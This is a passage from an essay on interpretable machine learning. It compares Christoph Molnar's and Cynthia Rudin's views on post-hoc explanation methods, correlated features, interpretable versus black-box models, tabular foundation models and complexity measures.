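This averaging is close to Molnar's reason for his largest concession, a warning against using attribution methods to justify high-stakes decisions. In *Methods Overview* he says these methods are themselves a kind of model, or at least a complex estimate, on top of the model they describe.

The choice of comparison data shows what he means. The contribution of +4 for *a* came from comparing the case with two rows in which *a* averaged 4. If the case were compared with a group in which *a* averaged 6 and *b* averaged 1, the average prediction would be 19 and *a* would contribute nothing, even though the model, the person and the prediction were the same. Molnar treats this flexibility as an advantage for someone exploring data, who can ask how a case differs from various groups. But it also lets a lender change the stated reasons for refusing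 someone a loan by changing the comparison.

He thinks ceteris paribus plots and counterfactual explanations are better suited to justification because they show the model's own predictions. A ceteris paribus plot shows how one person's prediction changes as a single feature changes. A counterfactual explanation gives changes that would have led to a different result. For the case (6, 2), lowering *a* to 4 would reduce the prediction from 16 to 12, and anyone with access to the model can confirm this by running it. Rudin's argument about imitation doesn't apply to these methods because they don't use a second model.

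A true counterfactual can still be selective. Raising *b* from 2 to 3⅓ would also bring the prediction to 12, so two people with identical records could receive different but equally correct explanations. Molnar helped develop a search method that returns several counterfactuals, with different trade-offs between how few features change, how much they change and how realistic the result is. Showing several is more honest than showing one, though somebody still decides which to show. Each counterfactual covers a single case, so counterfactuals are more useful for appealing a decision than for auditing a model.

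The concession covers the most popular tools in the field. Molnar said in the interview that nobody should rely on a single method, but that if he had to choose one, it would be SHAP, because it is so versatile. So he recommends it mainly for debugging and exploration, and his support doesn't fully extend to using it to tell applicants why they were turned down.

### Correlated features and people who could not exist

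The other major weakness affects SHAP as well as PDPs and PFI, the methods Molnar worked on most. All three change some features without regard to the others, and when features are correlated this may produce impossible cases. Suppose a model predicts salaries from age and years of professional experience. To compute the PDP at 30 years of experience, the analyst sets experience to 30 years for everybody, including the 20-year-olds. Molnar's thesis uses this example, and his chapter on PDPs has a similar one about a two-metre-tall person who weighs less than 50 kg.

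The training data included no such people, so the model's predictions for them may be unreasonable. If the small model were changed to add 20 whenever *a* is above 4 and *b* is below 1, its predictions for the data would stay the same, because neither row meets both conditions. But the PDP at *a* = 5 uses the invented row (5, 0), whose prediction would rise from 20 to 40, raising the average from 17 to 27. The plot would show a large effect that occurs in no actual case. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021) reports that this kind of shuffling can "vastly over-emphasize correlated features" in both importance scores and PDPs.

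The plot describes the model accurately, since the model would predict 40 for (5, 0). Molnar and his co-authors describe a conflict between being true to the model and being true to the data. An explanation needs to be true to the model for an engineer who wants to know how a system would react to strange inputs, and true to the data for a scientist who wants to learn about salaries.

Molnar and colleagues advise analysts to check for dependence before they interpret anything, and to use a measure that detects curved relationships, because an ordinary correlation coefficient can be near zero when two features are closely related. Molnar then offers several ways to avoid the impossible cases:

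- Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots use only small, local changes. For people with 9 to 11 years of experience, the analyst predicts each salary once with 9 years and once with 11, and averages the differences. Adding up these averages over all the intervals gives the curve, and no 20-year-old ever receives 30 years of experience.
- Conditional methods draw the replacement values from similar cases, so a 40-year-old gets the experience of some other person of about 40.
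- Subgroup methods split the data into groups within which the features are less dependent, and compute an ordinary PDP or PFI in each.
- Grouped methods shuffle correlated features together and report one importance for the whole group.

Each method has drawbacks. ALE plots can look odd for simple linear models with interactions. In *Permutation Feature Importance*, Molnar calls drawing realistic replacement values an even more difficult task than the original prediction problem. Conditional methods also change what is being measured. Conditional PFI measures what a feature adds once the others are known, so if two features are copies of each other, both can score close to zero even though the model uses both. *Importance and Effects with Dependent Features* (2020), by Molnar and three colleagues, gives the example of two features with the same weight in a linear model and the same ordinary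 PFI. One has a lower conditional PFI simply because it is correlated with another feature.

Conditional PDPs carry a more serious risk, since they can show an effect for a feature that the model doesn't use. If a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history alone, a conditional PDP for race would still show a difference if black and white defendants differ in age and record. Anyone who took that plot as a description of the formula would repeat the mistake that Rudin thinks ProPublica made with COMPAS. An ordinary PDP for race would be flat, correctly showing that the model doesn't use race. But drawing one requires running the model on altered records, which the owner of a secret model can refuse to allow. Model-agnostic methods can therefore help explain a model that is too complicated to read, but not a secret one unless its owner cooperates.

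At the end of his thesis, Molnar doubts that any of these remedies will solve the problem. He suspects that analysts treat dependence as a technical nuisance when they should ask why the features are related and whether separating their effects means anything in the real world. Answering those questions would require explicit assumptions about cause and effect, which most predictive models don't contain. A readable model doesn't provide them either. The weight on experience in a linear regression describes how the prediction changes when experience rises and age stays fixed, which is no more meaningful than the PDP for an impossible case such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience.

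## Choosing between an interpretable model and a black box

Molnar defends methods for explaining black boxes, but in the pitfalls paper he and his colleagues call it a common mistake to use a complex model when an interpretable one predicts equally well or only negligibly worse. He writes in his thesis that every comparison of models should include interpretable ones, and that anyone who picks a black box has to justify it with a relevant gain in performance.

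### The rule and how to apply it

Molnar and colleagues suggest starting with linear regression or a decision tree and moving on to GAMs, which add up one curve per feature. An analyst can make this move gradually with component-wise boosting. The algorithm starts with the same prediction for every data point. At each step it fits a small correction to each feature separately and adds only the one that reduces the error most. After a few steps the model uses a handful of features, and further steps can bring in more features, curves and interactions. The analyst can check how much accuracy each stage adds and stop when the gain no longer justifies making the model harder to interpret.

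They would accept a complex model only if its advantage is "both significant and relevant", and they leave that judgment to the practitioner. A gain is significant if it is unlikely to be due to chance, and relevant if it matters in practice. A lead of five percentage points could easily be luck on a hundred test cases. With a million test cases, a lead of half a point is almost certainly real, but a lender might still prefer the interpretable model.

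Molnar's rule comes close to Rudin's weaker policy proposal, a duty to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. His rule is stricter about the choice of model, since a developer who finds no relevant gain from a black box should drop it. Rudin's proposal requires more disclosure, so outsiders can dispute the published figure, which they couldn't do with a judgment that a company makes in private.

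Molnar's own habits are a little different. In *Beyond Boosted Trees*, a 2026 episode of Clark and Mangalik's podcast, he said that his "reflex" on a new task is to try a random forest. It works without tuning and quickly shows how well he can expect to predict. This is compatible with the rule if he later compares the forest with a readable model, and the forest's score helps to measure any predictive performance lost by using the readable model. But someone who already has a good score may not put much effort into the readable model.

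### What interpretability costs in accuracy

Molnar and colleagues collected several older studies as evidence against the belief that complex models always predict better. David Hand found in the 2000s that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a well-known repository of data sets. Random forests, boosting and neural networks did not outperform logistic regression in a study of fetal growth abnormalities. Logistic regression also matched one boosting method and beat a support vector machine at predicting heart disease from health records. Simple classifiers were competitive in credit scoring too.

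These examples refute "always", but they don't show what usually happens, because the team chose them to make a point. The same paper opens by saying that machine learning has considerably outperformed traditional models on many tasks. Hand's figure also allows for a loss of almost a tenth, which could well matter.

In *The Future of Interpretability*, Molnar says that black boxes typically predict better on big data sets, while interpretable models with good assumptions often do better on small ones. The assumptions make up for some of the missing data.

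Black boxes do better in newer benchmarks, though not everywhere. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 kinds of model on 51 data sets picked by hand from 1,053. It tests most kinds of model with a default setting, with 200 random settings, and as an ensemble that combines several settings.

The interpretable models in the comparison included linear models and the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds a GAM's curves from many small trees. Boosted trees were still competitive, and the best neural networks matched or beat them after tuning and ensembling. Pipelines that combine several kinds of model performed best, but they are even harder to interpret than a single black box.

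*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) is a smaller comparison on 24 real data sets, with five-fold cross-validation and no tuning for individual data sets. XGBoost, a form of boosted trees, beat the GAM on 12 of the 14 data sets where the task was to predict a number, but on only 5 of the 10 where it was to predict a class. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Classification accuracy depends only on whether each prediction falls on the right side of a threshold, so it can stay the same when predictions improve in ways that would reduce a numerical error.

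Interactions between features are most of what a GAM misses. The same paper introduces CALM, a model that gives a feature several curves, each for specified conditions. In a model of hourly bike rentals, 8 a.m. adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off, whereas a GAM has to use one averaged curve. On the data sets where XGBoost beat the GAM, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap in regression and 31% in classification. GAMs with extra terms for pairs of features were often even more accurate.

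CALM also combines the two approaches, using a post-hoc method to help build an interpretable model. Its training algorithm first fits a black box and checks where the individual curves behind a partial dependence plot differ. It splits the data there and then fits readable curves to the data. The resulting interpretable model makes the predictions.

Developers can't always know in advance which readable model to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared nine interpretable methods on 137 regression data sets and seven on 79 classification data sets. In regression, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were consistently ahead. In classification, there was no stable ranking. Bail and credit decisions are usually classification tasks, so anyone who applies Molnar's rule there has to try several readable models before concluding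 that none is good enough.

### Models that have already seen millions of tables

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of tables. Many of these tables are artificial. A program draws a random network of causes and effects, generates data from it, and hides some of the variables, much as real data sets leave out things nobody measured. An analyst gives the trained model a table of cases with known outcomes, along with the new cases. The model compares the new cases with the known ones and returns predictions in a single pass, without changing its weights.

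Tabular foundation models now lead the main benchmarks. TabArena rates models by the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss, and sets a random forest with default settings at 1,000 points. In the TabArena results in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the foundation model EXAONE-Tabular scores 1,747 with default settings and tuned CatBoost, a form of boosted trees, scores 1,382, so EXAONE-Tabular would be expected to win about nine times in ten. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a wider benchmark of 142 data sets, some of which test models on later dates or on new groups of cases. Foundation models held the top places on the benchmark's 44 regression data sets.

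Elo counts wins regardless of margin, so it can't settle whether a gain is relevant. *TabPFN-3.5* also reports the margin, measured as the average percentage by which the best method on each data set reduces a given model's error. This is 16.3% for tuned CatBoost and 9.0% for EXAONE-Tabular. Differences of that size might justify using a black box to warn of sepsis but not to set bail.

The results also weaken Molnar's exception for small data sets. A pretrained network has already learned assumptions from artificial tables, so it doesn't need much data from the task itself. Erickson and colleagues found in 2025 that foundation models excelled on smaller data sets, and a version of TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on both the 36 smallest and the 15 largest data sets in TabArena. But the benchmark leaves out data sets with fewer than 500 training cases, and many medical studies are smaller than that.

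Molnar's work has shifted accordingly. He is writing a book, *Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), and says on its web page that these models "increasingly" beat the state of the art. He was more cautious in his newsletter post *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)*, where he wrote that they "may" beat boosted trees. He noted that people from the lab behind TabPFN help run TabArena, though he had no reason to suspect anything improper. He preferred TabICL v2, which is fast, accurate and fully open source, but he had tried only a few models, on toy data.

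Molnar doesn't think foundation models make interpretation much harder in principle. When Clark and Mangalik suggested that boosted trees were almost perfectly explainable, he replied that they are "arguably" black boxes too, and that people have simply learned to use tools such as Shapley values on them. Model-agnostic tools also work on foundation models.

Post-hoc explanations take longer to compute for tabular foundation models. In *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models*, Molnar reports that permutation feature importance took 104 seconds on his laptop for a table of 1,000 rows. It needed 26 times as many predictions as scoring the test data, and foundation models predict slowly. Methods that rely on retraining compare better on speed. One of them removes a feature, retrains the model and measures how much worse it predicts. This took about ten times as long as permutation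 importance for a random forest, but about the same time for TabICL, because "retraining" TabICL just means another pass without that column. However, permutation importance measures how much one model relies on a feature, while retraining measures how well a new model can predict without it.

None of this would satisfy Rudin, since the tools still describe a network that nobody can read, but a different design might. *GAMformer* (Mueller, Siems and colleagues, 2024) uses a pretrained network to produce the curves of a GAM. People can read the GAM, which makes the predictions, even though they can't read the network that produced its curves. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) instead bases predictions explicitly on known cases that a person can look up. If such designs come close to the accuracy of the leading models, developers will find it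 harder to show that a black box brings a relevant gain.

### Two conclusions from the Rashomon effect

In machine learning, the Rashomon effect means that many models can predict about equally well but work differently. The name comes from a 1950 film in which characters give incompatible accounts of the same murder. Rudin infers from the effect that a large set of good models probably contains a simple one. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar concludes that the effect makes it unclear which model to interpret.

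Both can be right. Suppose that everyone in a company's records started work at 22, so experience always equals age minus 22. Two models of salary, in thousands of euros, then fit equally well:

- salary = 18 + age
- salary = 40 + years of experience

The two models give the same prediction for every employee in the records. Rudin's conclusion holds because the company has two simple, accurate models. Molnar's also holds, because the explanation is ambiguous even though both models are simple. One model attributes the whole difference in pay to age, the other attributes it to experience, and the data don't show which is right.

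The choice also affects predictions. For a 40-year-old newcomer with five years of experience, the first model predicts 58,000 euros and the second 45,000. Someone who can read both models will notice the difference and can choose the one that makes sense for such cases. That is a good reason to want readable models, but making the choice requires knowledge from outside the data.

Rudin's inference is only probable, so developers still have to check it. Where XGBoost clearly beats a GAM, that GAM isn't among the best models, although an interpretable model of some other form might be. Molnar's worry has some empirical support. CALM's developers refitted it five times on each data set, leaving out a different fifth of the rows each time. For 71% of the features, all five versions had the same structure. For the other 29%, what a reader learned about how features interact would have depended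 on which rows were left out.

### When a model describes the world

A bank can learn how an interpretable model works by reading it directly. But Molnar says in *Methods Overview* that a scientist who studies a model in place of the data, to learn how the world works, needs a theoretical link between the model's structure and reality. If another model predicts better, the scientist has to argue that the less accurate one still represents the data correctly.

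A simulation by Molnar and colleagues shows why the rival matters. They generated data from this rule, plus random noise:

outcome = X₁² + X₂ − 5X₁X₂

A linear regression is easy to read, but its straight lines can't represent the square or the product in the true relationship, and it predicted badly on both training and new data. A random forest fitted the training data well but did much worse on new data, and its partial dependence plots were jagged. A support vector machine predicted well on both, and its plots came closest to the true curves. Here the support vector machine, a black box, described the true relationship better than the interpretable model did, and the errors on new data indicated which model to trust.

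Good predictions aren't enough to establish causation, however. Molnar, Giuseppe Casalicchio and Bernd Bischl give the example of forecasting tomorrow's weather from wet ground. Wet ground is a useful clue because it indicates today's weather, but hosing down the street won't bring rain tomorrow. They ask analysts to state their assumptions, whether they use a classical statistical model or interpret a black box.

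For PDPs and PFI, Molnar and his co-authors make the main assumption explicit. They first define what the plot should recover, by imagining the same calculation applied to the true relationship instead of the model. They then assume that the model is unbiased. This means that if someone trained it on many fresh data sets, its predictions would be right on average for every case:

average of model(x) over training sets = truth(x)

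A PDP is itself an average of predictions. So if the equation holds for every row the plot uses, it also holds for the plot:

average of PDP of the model over training sets = PDP of the truth

A single partial dependence plot (PDP) can still be off by chance, so the analyst has to estimate how much it would vary from one training set to another. Molnar calls the model's unbiasedness a strong assumption. Many accurate models violate it by design, accepting some bias in return for more stable predictions. Correlated features make the assumption harder to defend, since the plot then uses unrealistic invented rows, such as one for a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience. Even an accurate PDP describes an association, which may not be causal.

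Molnar extended this into a general case for machine learning in research with the philosopher and machine learning researcher Timo Freiesleben. Their book, *Supervised Machine Learning for Science*, is subtitled "How to stop worrying and love your black box", though its argument is more cautious than that suggests. In *Supervised Machine Learning for Science is published*, Molnar explains that they were dissatisfied with researchers who train a model, print the feature importances and call it science. Scientists also want to know how certain a prediction is and what would happen if they intervened. The book therefore combines prediction with work on causality, uncertainty, robustness and domain knowledge. Its chapter on interpretability draws on their research into linking models to phenomena, which includes *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, König and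 colleagues, 2024), a paper Molnar co-wrote.

According to the book, scientists can use prediction for more than checking the finished model. They can build their domain knowledge into a model, and they can test a belief by seeing whether it improves predictions. On the podcast The AI Fundamentalists, Molnar and Freiesleben discussed how science traditionally builds models from simple to complex, while machine learning often starts with complex ones. By that description, the rule of starting simple is closer to practice in science than in machine learning.

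### Measuring complexity

Rudin complained that DARPA's famous chart of accuracy against explainability had no units on its axes. Molnar and his co-authors have proposed three measures that could supply some. All three need only a model's predictions, so they work on any model:

- The number of features used counts the features that affect the predictions.
- Interaction strength is the share of the variation in predictions that remains after adding up one accumulated local effects curve per feature. For a model without interactions it is zero.
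- Main effect complexity is the average number of straight segments needed to approximate those curves. For a linear model it is one.

The small model from earlier, 10 + 2a − 3b, scores two, zero and one on these measures. Developers can search for models that do well on both these measures and accuracy, and plot the results. The plot would show how much accuracy a few more features or stronger interactions add on their own data, so they can decide whether the gain is relevant.

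The measures describe the shape of a model's predictions, but readability also depends on how the model presents them. In an online study, CALM's developers asked 25 people how predicted bike rentals would change with the hour. Participants answered 54% of the questions correctly using CALM's curves and 34% using a GAM that showed interactions as heatmaps. Everyone saw the two models in the same order, so practice may explain some of the difference. Rudin's three rules for Broward County, a more extreme case, combine age with sex and with prior offences. They therefore contain interactions that a GAM with thirty curves would lack, yet most people would find the rules far easier to read.
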